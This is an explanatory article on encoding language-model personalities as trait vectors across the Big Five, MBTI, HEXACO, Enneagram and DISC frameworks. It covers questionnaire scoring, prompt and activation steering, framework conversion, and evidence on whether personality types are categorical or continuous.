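# Representing the personality traits of language models as continuous vectors for steering behaviour

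## Personality types, personality traits and prompted language models

A trait vector is a list of real numbers, one for each personality trait. Each number gives the strength of a trait that someone wants a language model to show, or that a test measures in the model's replies. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. To steer a model, researchers pick the numbers, turn them into written instructions, and check the model's replies against the numbers. The traits and the questionnaires used to measure them come from personality psychology and long predate language models.

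### Types and traits

A personality type is a category that a person either belongs to or does not, while a trait is a dimension on which everyone has some level. If introvert and extravert are types, a colleague who chats easily at lunch but leaves most parties early has to be put in one or the other. If extraversion is a trait, the same colleague can be placed on a scale from very quiet to very outgoing, perhaps slightly above the middle. Edward Diener and Richard Lucas note in *Personality Traits*, a chapter of Noba's online psychology textbook, that most people who take a test of extraversion score near the middle and few score at either end. Splitting the scale at the middle to make two types therefore separates many people who barely differ.

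A trait score also describes average behaviour. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that people behave much less consistently than trait words suggest. For example, a child who cheats on a test may follow every rule in a game. According to Noba, the debate that followed settled on a middle view, that traits predict how people act on average across many situations but are often poor at predicting a single act. The same caution seems right for language models, where "extraversion 0.8" can at best describe a tendency over many replies.

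### Five frameworks

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 discrete types by four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Katharine Cook Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based it on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. Each type has a four-letter code, such as INTJ, in which N stands for intuition because I stands for introversion. Psychologists have long criticised the MBTI's validity and reliability. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this criticism but bases its prompts on the MBTI.

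The Big Five model describes personality with continuous scores on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Their initials give the model its other name, OCEAN. It grew out of work by Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert, who in 1936 searched the dictionary and collected almost 18,000 words that describe people. Later researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups things which vary together, to find the few dimensions underlying these words. A person's score on one trait is a poor predictor of their scores on the other four, so a description needs all five numbers.

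HEXACO is continuous too, with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion (the X), agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* describes people high in honesty-humility as unwilling to manipulate others for gain and uninterested in luxury, and people low in it as ready to flatter and to break rules for profit. Besides adding honesty-humility, HEXACO defines some of the other traits differently from the Big Five. According to *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity*, its emotionality and agreeableness are roughly rotated versions of Big Five neuroticism and agreeableness. For example, a quick temper lowers a person's agreeableness in HEXACO, while the Big Five counts anger under neuroticism.

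The Enneagram sorts people into nine discrete types. *The Enneagram*, a primer for psychiatry residents, gives each type a basic fear, a basic desire and a predictable pattern of behaviour under stress. The evidence for exactly nine types is thin. A 2021 systematic review with the same main title covered 104 samples and found mixed evidence of reliability and validity, and factor analyses typically found fewer than nine factors.

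Most people encounter DISC as a set of categories, but the underlying measurement can be continuous. The letters stand for dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, and the model is based on a scheme that William Moulton Marston published in 1928. In the version described in Wiley's *Everything DiSC Research Report* (2026), a person's answers give scores on eight scales, which determine the position of a dot on a circle. The circle is divided into 12 equal sectors, and the dot's sector determines the person's category. The dot's distance from the centre shows how pronounced the style is.

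Trait names can be misleading because different frameworks define them differently. Conscientiousness in DISC describes a private, analytical person, while in the Big Five it describes a careful and hardworking one. A trait vector is therefore hard to interpret unless its author names the framework.

### How a questionnaire produces a number

An inventory is a standard personality questionnaire with a fixed key that combines the answers into trait scores. Its items are short statements about oneself, answered on a scale that often has five steps, from "very inaccurate" (1) to "very accurate" (5). Some items, called reverse-keyed items, describe the opposite of the trait, so on a five-point scale the scorer converts an answer of *a* to 6 − *a*, and a 5 counts as 1. Scorers using the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of such items, then add up the values.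 Many researchers also divide the total by the number of items, which puts the score back on the 1-to-5 scale.

Donnellan, Oswald and colleagues (2006), in *The mini-IPIP scales*, introduced an inventory short enough to score by hand, with four items for each Big Five trait. In the extraversion scale, IPIP's key counts two items directly and reverses the other two. Suppose someone answers like this:

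| Item | Key | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | + | 3 | 3 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | + | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | − | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Keep in the background | − | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

The values add up to 14, so the average is 14 / 4 = 3.5. In the norms that Noba prints with the scale, 14 is the lowest total labelled "high". If this person had answered 4 to the last item, the total would have been 13 and the label "neither high nor low", although the average would have fallen only to 3.25.

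The reversed items also keep people who agree with everything from getting a high score. If two of four items are reversed, someone who answers 5 to all of them gets 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12, an average of 3, which is the middle of the scale. A moderate person could also average 3, so a careful scorer checks the spread of the scored values too.

That check matters for language models. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, gave six models a 120-item inventory that they built largely from IPIP statements. BART, an older model not trained to follow instructions, averaged 3.00 on openness, which looks like a moderate personality. But its item values had a standard deviation of 2.00, and on a 1-to-5 scale that combination is possible only if half the values are 1 and half are 5. BART most likely gave the same extreme answer to every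 statement.

Scoring all five traits gives a trait vector. From the answers of 619,150 people, Jiang and colleagues calculated the human average, in OCEAN order, as (3.44, 3.60, 3.41, 3.66, 2.80). OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with no personality requested, scored (3.50, 3.83, 4.00, 3.58, 3.12), which is its baseline profile and the starting point for any steering. Jiang and colleagues took the closeness of such figures as evidence of a human-like personality. This is hard to accept in full for GPT-3.5, because its answers on openness were rather scattered, with a standard deviation of 1.76 against 1.06 for the average person, even though their mean was close to the human one. Alpaca, a much smaller model, had a spread far closer to the human one.

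### How a prompt changes a model's output

What a language model has learned sits in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes. The weights stay the same when someone uses the model, and only the input text changes. The model takes in that text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. If *x* is a user's question and *y* a possible reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

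p(y | prompt, x) = p(y₁ | prompt, x) × p(y₂ | prompt, x, y₁) × …

where the vertical bar means "given". The prompt is the text that a developer puts in front of the question, for instance "You are an extraverted person". It appears in every factor on the right-hand side, so a new prompt can shift the probability of every word in the reply. This is what people mean when they say that a prompt conditions a model: the same weights give a different distribution over outputs.

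An inventory item makes the shift easy to see, because the whole reply can be a single digit. Here are some invented numbers for the item "Am the life of the party":

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
| "You are an extraverted person" | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 4.29 |

The size of the shift depends on how the distribution is read. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues ranked the possible answers by probability and presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. If only the top-ranked answer is kept, the score of the model in the table rises from 3 to 5. Besta and colleagues had the model answer each item five times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Averaging repeated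 answers of that kind would give a rise from roughly 3.25 to 4.29. Two teams could therefore honestly report different trait scores for the same model and prompt.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short description of a person can affect a model's behaviour because the training text contains the words of people with many different personalities. On this account, the model can produce all of these personalities but shows only a blend of them until a prompt narrows the range. The history of the Big Five fits this explanation, since its traits were derived from ordinary descriptive words, and a prompt made of such words should be close to what the model has seen. The explanation remains a conjecture, because experiments that look only at a model's answers cannot show what happens inside it.

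### Three meanings of "vector"

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and papers on personality in language models use the word for three quite different objects.

People can interpret trait coordinates. In a Big Five vector such as (0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1), with traits scored from 0 to 1, the third number is extraversion, and anyone who wants a livelier model can raise it. The term "trait vector" refers only to lists of this kind.

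While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of intermediate numbers, often thousands of them. Researchers can look for a pattern in those numbers, called a direction, that goes with, say, outgoing replies. Adding this pattern to the list while the model runs is known as activation steering. A person may label the whole pattern "extraversion", but its individual numbers have no established meanings.

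A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training finds these numbers by trial and correction. In a soft prompt, a developer gives the model extra embeddings that don't correspond to any words, after adjusting them until the model behaves as wanted.

Researchers use terms loosely enough to cause confusion. Besta and colleagues, for example, call their trait coordinates a "personality embedding", although the coordinates are not learned through training and each has a plain psychological name.

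### From switching one trait to setting them all

The earliest of these methods could only push a trait up or down, with no levels in between. Jiang and colleagues first told GPT-3.5 "You are a/an X person", where X named one Big Five trait. In a fuller version, they replaced the trait's name with several descriptive words from psychology, had the model write a short portrait of such a person, and used the portrait as the prompt. For the low end of a trait, they started from antonyms. The portrait raised GPT-3.5's openness from 3.50 to 4.54 and its agreeableness from 3.58 to the maximum of 5.00. The one-line prompt matched the portrait on extraversion (4.58 for both), but telling the model it was neurotic lowered its neuroticism score from 3.12 to 2.83. Serapio-García and colleagues then introduced nine graded levels by putting qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" in front of trait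 adjectives. In a second experiment they set all five traits at once, though only to the lowest or highest level. By 2025 Besta and colleagues had described a general form in which any framework assigns an agent a point in a space with one axis per trait, but their own prompts still named or described one of the 16 MBTI types. A full trait vector combines these advances by setting every trait in one request, with any level allowed for each.

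Steering a model with such a vector takes four steps.

1. **Choose the vector.** A developer who wants a calm, orderly and rather quiet assistant might pick the Big Five values above: openness 0.5, conscientiousness 0.9, extraversion 0.3, agreeableness 0.7, neuroticism 0.1.
2. **Render it.** Rendering means turning the numbers into the text of a prompt. Conscientiousness 0.9 might become "extremely organised" and extraversion 0.3 "a bit reserved". English has fewer shades than the number line, so some precision can disappear already at this point.
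3. **Generate.** The model receives the prompt together with a user's message or a test item, and produces its replies with the weights it always had.
4. **Measure.** The developer scores the model's answers to an inventory, or asks readers to judge its free writing, as Jiang and colleagues did with 100 people and a set of short essays. Suppose the model gives the four extraversion answers from the worked example, with their average of 3.5. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is (3.5 − 1) / 4 = 0.625, and since the request was 0.3, the model has come out more than twice as extraverted as the developer wanted.

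## Writing personality frameworks as vectors

Comparing a requested extraversion of 0.3 with a measured 0.625 makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale. The Big Five provides such scales, but a Myers-Briggs (MBTI) or Enneagram type is a label, and labels can't be subtracted from one another. Besta and colleagues propose a common notation that represents the MBTI, the Big Five, HEXACO, the Enneagram and DISC as lists of numbers, but these lists behave quite differently when used to compare or steer agents.

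### A framework as a function

A function takes an input and returns one output. Besta and colleagues treat a personality framework as a function F that takes an agent and returns n real numbers:

F: Agent → Rⁿ

Rⁿ is the set of all lists of n real numbers. It can be treated as a space with one axis for each trait, and F(agent), the agent's trait vector, is the agent's position in that space. The input to F may also be a prompt, because the same model behaves differently under two prompts and so counts as two agents here.

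A personality type T can be represented in this space as either a region or a single point. The region contains all the vectors that meet certain conditions, such as extraversion above 0.5, and determines whether an agent belongs to the type. The point is the mean vector μ_T of the type, which developers can use as a target.

These are the five encodings:

| Framework | Entries | Set | Extra rule |
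|---|---|---|---|
| MBTI | (E, I), (S, N), (T, F), (J, P) | [0, 1]⁸ | each pair adds up to 1 |
| Big Five | O, C, E, A, N | [0, 1]⁵ | none |
| HEXACO | H, E, X, A, C, O | [0, 1]⁶ | none |
| Enneagram | T₁ to T₉ | {0, 1}⁹ | exactly one entry is 1 |
| DISC | D, I, S, C | [0, 1]⁴ | none |

Here [0, 1]⁵ means five numbers, each anywhere from 0 to 1, while {0, 1}⁹ means nine numbers, each either 0 or 1.

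The same letter can stand for different traits in different frameworks. The letter I means introversion in the MBTI but influence, an outgoing and persuasive style, in DISC, so an I value of 0.9 describes a quiet agent in the first and a talkative one in the second. Similarly, E is extraversion in the Big Five but emotionality in HEXACO.

### An INTJ in eight numbers and in four

Suppose a test gives an agent extraversion 0.30, sensing 0.20, thinking 0.90 and judging 0.60. Each pair adds up to 1, so the other four values follow, and the full list is

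[(0.30, 0.70), (0.20, 0.80), (0.90, 0.10), (0.60, 0.40)].

The larger number in each pair determines the corresponding letter of the type. Introversion, intuition, thinking and judging all exceed 0.5, so the agent is an INTJ. An agent that scored exactly 0.5 on any pair would have no type under this rule.

Only four of the eight numbers can vary freely, so four are enough. In their main text, Besta and colleagues also use a four-number form, with letters taken from the type itself. For an INTJ the list is [I, N, T, J], here (0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.60). These lists can be compared only within one type. An ESFP with E 0.70, S 0.80, F 0.90 and P 0.60 would have the same list as this INTJ, despite having the opposite preferences. Comparing agents across types requires one set of letters for all of them, for example [E, S, T, J], which gives (0.30, 0.20, 0.90, 0.60) for the INTJ and (0.70, 0.80,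 0.10, 0.40) for the ESFP.

In the INTJ region, I, N, T and J each run from 0.5 to 1, so its centre is at 0.75 on all four. The agent's distance from the centre is

√((0.70 − 0.75)² + (0.80 − 0.75)² + (0.90 − 0.75)² + (0.60 − 0.75)²) = √0.05 ≈ 0.224.

With eight numbers, every difference appears twice, because an agent that is 0.05 too low on introversion is also 0.05 too high on extraversion. The distance becomes √0.10 ≈ 0.316, which is larger by a factor of √2. This factor is the same for every pair of agents, so it doesn't change which of two agents is closer. But if a developer combines the eight MBTI numbers with the five Big Five numbers to calculate one overall error, each MBTI difference counts twice.

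The gap to the nearest boundary shows how clearly an agent belongs to a type better than its distance from the centre does. An agent at 0.95 on all four preferences lies 0.40 from the centre, farther than the agent in the example, yet it is much more clearly an INTJ. Its nearest boundary is 0.45 away, while the example agent's is only 0.10 away. The example agent would become an INTP if its judging score fell from 0.60 to just below 0.50.

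### What an introversion of 0.7 means

In the general definition given by Besta and colleagues, each entry in the vector is the intensity of a trait, but in their MBTI encoding, each pair of entries is a probability distribution over two mutually exclusive traits. An introversion of 0.7 could therefore mean that the agent is always fairly introverted, or that it has a 70% chance of being an introvert and a 30% chance of being an extravert.

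If 0.7 is a strength, every reply should be fairly reserved, but if it is a probability and the agent draws afresh for each reply, about seven in ten should be thoroughly reserved and the rest thoroughly outgoing. The average is 0.7 either way, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46 in the second. A user would probably notice the difference within minutes, but a test that reports only averages would not detect it.

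Kerwin (2016), an MBTI trainer writing on the publisher's website, explains that the number attached to an MBTI preference shows how likely it is that the test has sorted the person correctly, not how strong the preference is. Someone with a "very clear" result for introversion is more likely to be an introvert than someone with a "slight" result, but may be no quieter. The Myers-Briggs Company compares the test to asking people whether they are right-handed or left-handed, rather than how much they use each hand. The 2018 version of the test uses latent class analysis to select and score items. This statistical method assumes that people belong to hidden groups and estimates who belongs to which.

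The MBTI's publisher interprets a score as a degree of confidence, so a developer who turns 0.7 into "be moderately introverted" is treating that confidence as a degree of introversion. Besta and colleagues openly depart from the publisher and propose treating the four preferences as continuous scales. They can do so whether or not data from human test-takers support distinct types, but the resulting numbers are no longer MBTI scores in the usual sense. For steering, it is more useful to interpret the number as the strength of a trait, because a developer normally wants a consistent character.

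### Turning test scores into values from 0 to 1

The Big Five encoding is the most natural of the five encodings, but it still needs a rule for converting questionnaire scores. Besta and colleagues call the entries normalised intensity scores but do not specify how to normalise them. A simple method rescales the 1-to-5 scale to 0-to-1, so that a score s becomes (s − 1) / 4. Another uses percentiles, where 0.6 means that 60% of people score lower.

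These methods place the average person at different values. The human averages that Jiang and colleagues calculated, (3.44, 3.60, 3.41, 3.66, 2.80) in OCEAN order, become (0.61, 0.65, 0.60, 0.67, 0.45) on the stretched scale. On a percentile scale, an average person would be near 0.5 on every trait. A request for agreeableness 0.6 therefore describes someone slightly less agreeable than average on the stretched scale, but more agreeable than most people on the percentile scale. Similarly, a vector of five 0.5s on the stretched scale describes someone less conscientious and a little more neurotic than average.

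HEXACO needs the same decision for six traits, and DISC for four. DISC has a further difficulty. The circle used in *Everything DiSC* places dominance opposite steadiness and influence opposite conscientiousness. In a simplified version, the position of a person's dot depends only on the differences D − S and I − C. An agent at (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), both forceful and patient, therefore lands exactly in the middle, as does an agent at 0.5 on all four traits. The four-number encoding distinguishes these agents, but a test that reported only the dot could not show which of the two requested profiles a model had matched.

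### Nine types at equal distances

The Enneagram encoding puts a single 1 in the position of the agent's type, so Type 6 is [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0]. Any two types differ by 1 in exactly two positions, so they are always √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The encoding therefore doesn't capture which types resemble each other.

People of different types do resemble each other to very different degrees. Sutton, Allinson and Williams (2013), in *Personality Type and Work-related Outcomes*, surveyed 416 people who had learned their Enneagram type in courses or workshops and gave them a Big Five questionnaire. These are the mean scores for four of the types, on a scale from 1 to 5, with emotional stability in place of its opposite, neuroticism:

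| Type | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.15 | 4.14 | 3.20 | 3.01 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 3.70 | 2.44 | 3.22 | 3.92 |
| 6 | 4.11 | 3.77 | 3.05 | 2.92 | 4.03 |
| 7 | 4.02 | 3.40 | 3.88 | 3.54 | 4.24 |

In this five-trait space, Types 1 and 6 are 0.45 apart, while Types 5 and 7 are 1.57 apart, mostly because of extraversion. The Enneagram code puts both pairs at the same distance, so getting Type 6 after requesting Type 1 counts as the same size of error as getting Type 7 after requesting Type 5. Most users would find the second error far more obvious. The code also can't represent a blend of two types, such as 0.5 in two positions, because every entry must be 0 or 1.

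According to the 2021 review *The Enneagram*, Enneagram theory holds that a person may take on features of a neighbouring type, called a wing, so a Type 6 who leans towards Type 7 is a "6w7". Besta and colleagues suggest giving the neighbouring types extra weights from 0 to 1. If a developer keeps the 1 in the sixth position and writes a weight of 0.3 in the seventh, the entries add up to 1.3. To keep the total at 1, the developer has to store the wings in a separate list or scale the two entries to 0.77 and 0.23, which leaves no entry equal to 1.

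Stress is even harder to represent. In the theory, people under stress take on features of the next type in one of two fixed loops, 1→4→2→8→5→7→1 and 3→9→6→3, and people who feel secure move the opposite way. One could write an agent's state as (1 − t) times its own type plus t times its stress type, where t is the current level of stress. A Type 1 agent at t = 0.25 would have 0.75 in the first position and 0.25 in the fourth. But the vector would then change during a conversation, and someone would have to decide what counts as stress for a language model.

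These additions may not be worth the trouble. *The Enneagram* reports a test in which people who arranged descriptions of the types by similarity put neighbouring types together no more often than chance. Two other studies found no sign that anxious people score higher on the type they are supposed to move towards. The averages from Sutton and colleagues also fit the idea of wings badly, since Type 6 is closest to Type 1 and farthest from its neighbour, Type 7.

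A simpler way to make the code continuous is to use the scores from the Riso-Hudson Enneagram Type Indicator, a widely used questionnaire. It presents 144 pairs of statements, and each choice adds a point to one of the nine types. The type with the highest total is the person's type. Dividing all nine totals by 144 gives nine numbers that add up to 1, without a theory of wings. This would also preserve close results, which seem to be common. In one study covered by *The Enneagram*, only 48% of participants had a top score at least three points above their second-highest.

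### Regions that leave traits unset

Besta and colleagues illustrate types in other frameworks with short verbal profiles. Their "Creative Strategist" has high openness, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism, which leaves extraversion and agreeableness unset. The profile also gives no cut-off for "high". If high means above 0.5 and low means below it, both of these agents are Creative Strategists, in OCEAN order:

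(0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1)

The first is withdrawn and hard to get along with, and the second is sociable and kind. The distance between them is 1.13, about half the maximum possible in this space (√5 ≈ 2.24), so the words cover a large region.

Such regions can also overlap. The "Diplomatic Mediator" has high agreeableness, high extraversion and low neuroticism, so the sociable agent above belongs to both types. The 16 MBTI regions cannot overlap, because only one preference in each pair can have the larger number. A label such as "Diplomatic Mediator" is therefore closer to a partial request than to a type in the usual sense.

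A developer steering a model has to decide what to do about the missing traits. They could set extraversion to the middle of the scale, 0.50, or to the human average of about 0.60. They could also leave it out of the prompt, in which case GPT-3.5 would start from its baseline of 4.00, or 0.75 on the stretched scale. Only leaving it out avoids imposing a level of extraversion that nobody asked for, but the result then depends on the model.

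Replacing a region with its mean gives a complete vector, but the mean depends on which agents are in the region. The centre of the INTJ region, 0.75 on each preference, is the mean if agents are spread symmetrically around it. But if most agents score close to the middle of each scale, as people tend to on extraversion, the mean might be nearer 0.65. The INTJ agent from the earlier example would then be 0.30 from its type's mean instead of 0.224, even though its scores are the same.

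The mean of a type can also describe its members poorly. Sutton and colleagues used Big Five scores to predict people's Enneagram types with 32% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The scores clearly contain information about type, but many people must lie closer to another type's average than to their own. *Personality types revisited* scores each person by their similarity to the mean profiles of several types, so nobody has to be entirely one type.

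Some of the verbal profiles may be wrong. Besta and colleagues describe Enneagram Type 4, the Individualist, as high in openness and emotionality and low in agreeableness. The Type 4s in the survey by Sutton and colleagues were open and emotionally unstable, but they averaged 4.28 on agreeableness, above the sample's mean of 4.14. The description might still hold for HEXACO agreeableness, which is a different trait. Besta and colleagues may have meant that one, since "emotionality" is a HEXACO term.

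### The same format but different axes

Two personality frameworks can both use lists of numbers but measure different traits, so their scores can't simply be averaged. Besta and colleagues show that their notation can hold vectors from any of the five frameworks, but they give no formula for converting one framework's vector into another's. The notation alone is therefore not enough to predict an INTJ agent's scores on a Big Five test.

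HEXACO and the Big Five share four trait names: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Besta and colleagues describe HEXACO's encoding as OCEAN with an added honesty dimension, although they also note that HEXACO redefines some traits. According to *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity*, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are roughly the same in both frameworks, so a developer could copy those three numbers across. Big Five agreeableness and neuroticism can't be copied in the same way, because HEXACO spreads their content over honesty-humility, agreeableness and emotionality.

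A simplified calculation shows what goes wrong. Let a and n be a person's Big Five agreeableness and neuroticism, measured in standard deviations from the average. HEXACO agreeableness points roughly towards high a and low n, and emotionality towards high a and high n. If the rotation were exactly 45 degrees, the formulas would be

HEXACO agreeableness = (a − n) / √2
HEXACO emotionality = (a + n) / √2

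Someone who is sympathetic but irritable and anxious, with a = 1 and n = 1, has a HEXACO agreeableness of 0, which is exactly average, and an emotionality of 1.41. Copying the Big Five scores directly would have made them clearly agreeable. The two frameworks define agreeableness differently. According to HEXACO's creators, quoted by the personality research website the SAPA Project, HEXACO agreeableness is about patience and flexibility, while the Big Five version includes sympathy and sentimentality.

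The real relationship is looser than a rotation of two traits. A 45-degree rotation would produce a correlation of 0.71 for both pairs. The correlations below come from a meta-analysis by Ludeke and colleagues, as quoted in *The effects of autonomous sensory meridian response (ASMR) on mood*, a study that used a HEXACO questionnaire. The last column gives the squared correlation, which is the share of variation the two scales have in common.

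| HEXACO trait | Big Five trait | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Extraversion | 0.81 | 66% |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | 0.76 | 58% |
| Openness | Openness | 0.74 | 55% |
| Emotionality | Neuroticism | 0.52 | 27% |
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness | 0.37 | 14% |

The Big Five and HEXACO agreeableness scales share a name but have less in common than Big Five neuroticism and HEXACO emotionality. If a person scores one standard deviation above average on Big Five agreeableness, the best linear prediction from that score alone puts their HEXACO agreeableness only 0.37 standard deviations above average.

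Researchers can translate between frameworks more accurately by using several traits at once, but they have to estimate the translation from the answers of people who completed both kinds of questionnaire. In *Using the Big Five Aspect Scales*, Ludeke, Bainbridge and colleagues combined four samples with 1,586 people from three countries and compared HEXACO with narrower components of the Big Five traits. Each HEXACO trait had a correlation of at least 0.51, positive or negative, with at least one of these components. This is enough for a useful estimate but far from an exact conversion. Five trait scores also cannot fully determine six, and HEXACO's honesty-humility trait has no direct counterpart in the Big Five. A formula fitted to human answers might also fail for a language model, because the model's traits may not vary together as people's do.

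### Measuring an agent and steering one

The function F maps an agent to a vector, but its definition leaves the method of measurement open, and several are possible. Besta and colleagues use the 16Personalities test, an online questionnaire that returns four scores from 0 to 100. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's internal activity instead. For each Big Five trait, the method runs the same inputs under a prompt for the high end, one for the low end and a neutral one, and averages the internal activity under each prompt. The difference between the high and low averages is the direction for the trait, and projection onto it gives a score from 0 to 100. Both methods fit the definition of F, but they measure different things, so equal scores from the two need not mean equal behaviour.

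Steering runs the other way. A developer starts with the vector v and needs a prompt. If G is the rule that turns vectors into prompts, M is the model, and F(M, p) is the vector measured when M runs under prompt p, the aim is

F(M, G(v)) ≈ v.

Knowing F does not provide G. A bathroom scale measures weight, but it contains no instructions for losing five kilograms.

The reverse problem usually has many solutions, because F maps a huge variety of prompts to just a few numbers. Besta and colleagues wrote three styles of prompt for their MBTI types, from a one-line tag to a long description that never mentions the MBTI. All three could lead to the same four scores and still produce agents that write quite differently, since the scores don't measure vocabulary, humour or length. Choosing between such prompts requires a criterion other than the vector.

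Some requests may have no good solution. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, telling GPT-3.5 that it was neurotic lowered its neuroticism score, though a different prompt may have worked. A solution for one model may also fail on another, because the equation includes M. A developer cannot always infer the vector from the prompt, either. One example prompt in the appendix by Besta and colleagues specifies an INTJ personality, but one of its sample answers begins "As a feeling personality", so a developer would have to measure where the agent falls between thinking and feeling.

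In principle, a developer can search for a solution by writing several candidate prompts, measuring the agent under each, and keeping the one whose vector is closest to v. This needs no formula for G, but it can take many test runs. It also has every weakness of the measurement, because it would select a prompt that improves only the questionnaire answers.

### Fixed types and intermediate values

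Besta and colleagues avoid most of the reverse problem by giving each agent one fixed type. In their experiments, which include a questionnaire check, story writing and strategic games, they prompt agents only with the 16 MBTI types. They never asked one agent to be 0.6 introverted and another 0.8, so the results cannot show whether the second would have been more introverted. The abstract claims that the approach "generalizes seamlessly" to other frameworks. This is true of the notation but remains a hypothesis for behaviour, since the experiments used only MBTI prompts.

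*Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) uses the MBTI's personality types because four either-or dimensions are easier to use and evaluate than five continuous ones, though it acknowledges the criticism of the MBTI's reliability and validity. Types leave fewer combinations to test. Four either-or preferences give 2⁴ = 16 agents, while five traits at three levels each give 3⁵ = 243. With the nine levels that Serapio-García and colleagues used for single traits, five traits would give 9⁵ = 59,049.

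## Whether personality types are points on continuous scales

Dividing a trait into nine levels is useful only if the middle levels describe someone. Besta and colleagues treat the Myers-Briggs (MBTI) preferences as continuous scales, but according to the theory behind the test, introverts and extraverts are two kinds of people. Psychologists have checked both views against people's answers since the 1950s, and the evidence mostly favours continuous scales.

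### One hump or two

If introverts and extraverts were two kinds of people, most scores on an introversion scale would probably lie near one end or the other, and a graph of them would have two humps (a bimodal distribution). If introversion is a matter of degree, the graph should have one hump near the middle.

In some early samples, the distribution of MBTI scores had several peaks. Lord (1958), in *Multimodal Score Distributions on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, devised a significance test for whether chance could explain them. A 1962 research report, *An Assessment of Some Structural Properties of the Jungian Personality Typology*, found no marked sign of two peaks. McCrae and Costa (1989), in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model*, tested 468 adults and also found no support for distinct types.

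Two humps later reappeared in MBTI scores when researchers calculated them with item response theory, which estimates a person's position on a hidden scale from their pattern of answers. Bess and Harvey (2002), in *Bimodal Score Distributions and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, traced the humps to the scoring program's default setting, which used only ten points along the scale for its calculations. With 50 points, the scores of about 12,000 people gathered in the centre. Bess and Harvey concluded that this removed a piece of evidence for types, but not that it disproved them.

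A graph of personality scores can have a single hump even when the scores come from two distinct groups. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped scores of the same spread form a single hump if their averages are at most two standard deviations apart. Hicks (1984), in *Conceptual and Empirical Analysis of Some Assumptions of an Explicitly Typological Theory*, proposed looking for a jump in behaviour at the midpoint of the scale instead of relying on the graph's shape. If people just above the midpoint had far more heart attacks than people just below it, most psychologists would accept that the two halves differ in kind, whatever the shape of the graph.

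Hicks compared 52 sensing and 52 intuitive employees of a rural school system in the American South, asking how many books they read and checking whether they had a library card. He found a sharp break at the midpoint between sensing and intuition on both measures, and another between extraversion and introversion on one of them. This is the best evidence for types in the MBTI literature covered here, but it's limited, because with 52 people on each side, a steep but smooth rise is hard to tell from a jump.

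The MBTI's scoring can also create a small gap by itself. In the version Hicks used, the scorer subtracts the smaller of two totals from the larger, doubles the difference and adds 1. For statistical work, the scorer then adds the result to 100 for introverts and subtracts it from 100 for extraverts. Someone with 14 points for introversion and 13 for extraversion gets 103, someone with the reverse gets 97, and nobody can get 100.

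### Testing for hidden categories

Taxometric methods look for categories in the way several signs of a trait vary together. One of them, MAXCOV, needs at least three signs, such as avoiding parties, speaking little and preferring to work alone. The researcher sorts people by the first sign, cuts the list into slices, and calculates the covariance of the other two signs within each slice. Suppose there really are two groups, and the signs are unrelated inside each group. In a slice where a share p of the people are introverts, the covariance is

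p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two groups' averages on the two signs. The term p(1 − p) is 0 in a slice with only one kind of person and reaches its maximum of 0.25 in an even mixture, so the graph has a peak. If there are no groups, the graph is usually much flatter.

*Are Jungian Preferences Really Categorical?* (Arnau, Green and colleagues, 2003) applied MAXCOV and a related procedure to the MBTI and two other questionnaires based on Jung's theory, and found continuous dimensions in all three.

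For years, researchers judged such graphs by eye, which could mislead them because lopsided scores can produce a peak even when there are no groups. A newer method simulates two sets of data that resemble the real data, one with categories and one without, and measures which set's graph is closer to the real one. The result is an index from 0 to 1, with values below 0.45 favouring a dimension and values above 0.55 favouring a category.

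In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) gathered 317 findings that used this index. About 76% favoured a dimension, 17% favoured a category, and the rest were ambiguous. Among 185 findings that did not use the index, 58% favoured a category, so many of the early "types" were probably products of the method. Findings on normal variation between people, including personality, had an average index of 0.36. The six most plausible categories were conditions or risks such as autism and problem gambling, not everyday traits like extraversion.

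Haslam and colleagues also checked for samples that mix two distinct groups, because a researcher who combines hospital patients with students may find a category that exists only because of how the participants were recruited. Studies of language models can have the same problem. Besta and colleagues found that their MBTI prompts separated agents clearly on three of the four axes and less clearly on sensing and intuition. Since they had prompted for 16 distinct types, clusters in the answers would show that the prompts worked, not that the model's personalities naturally fall into types.

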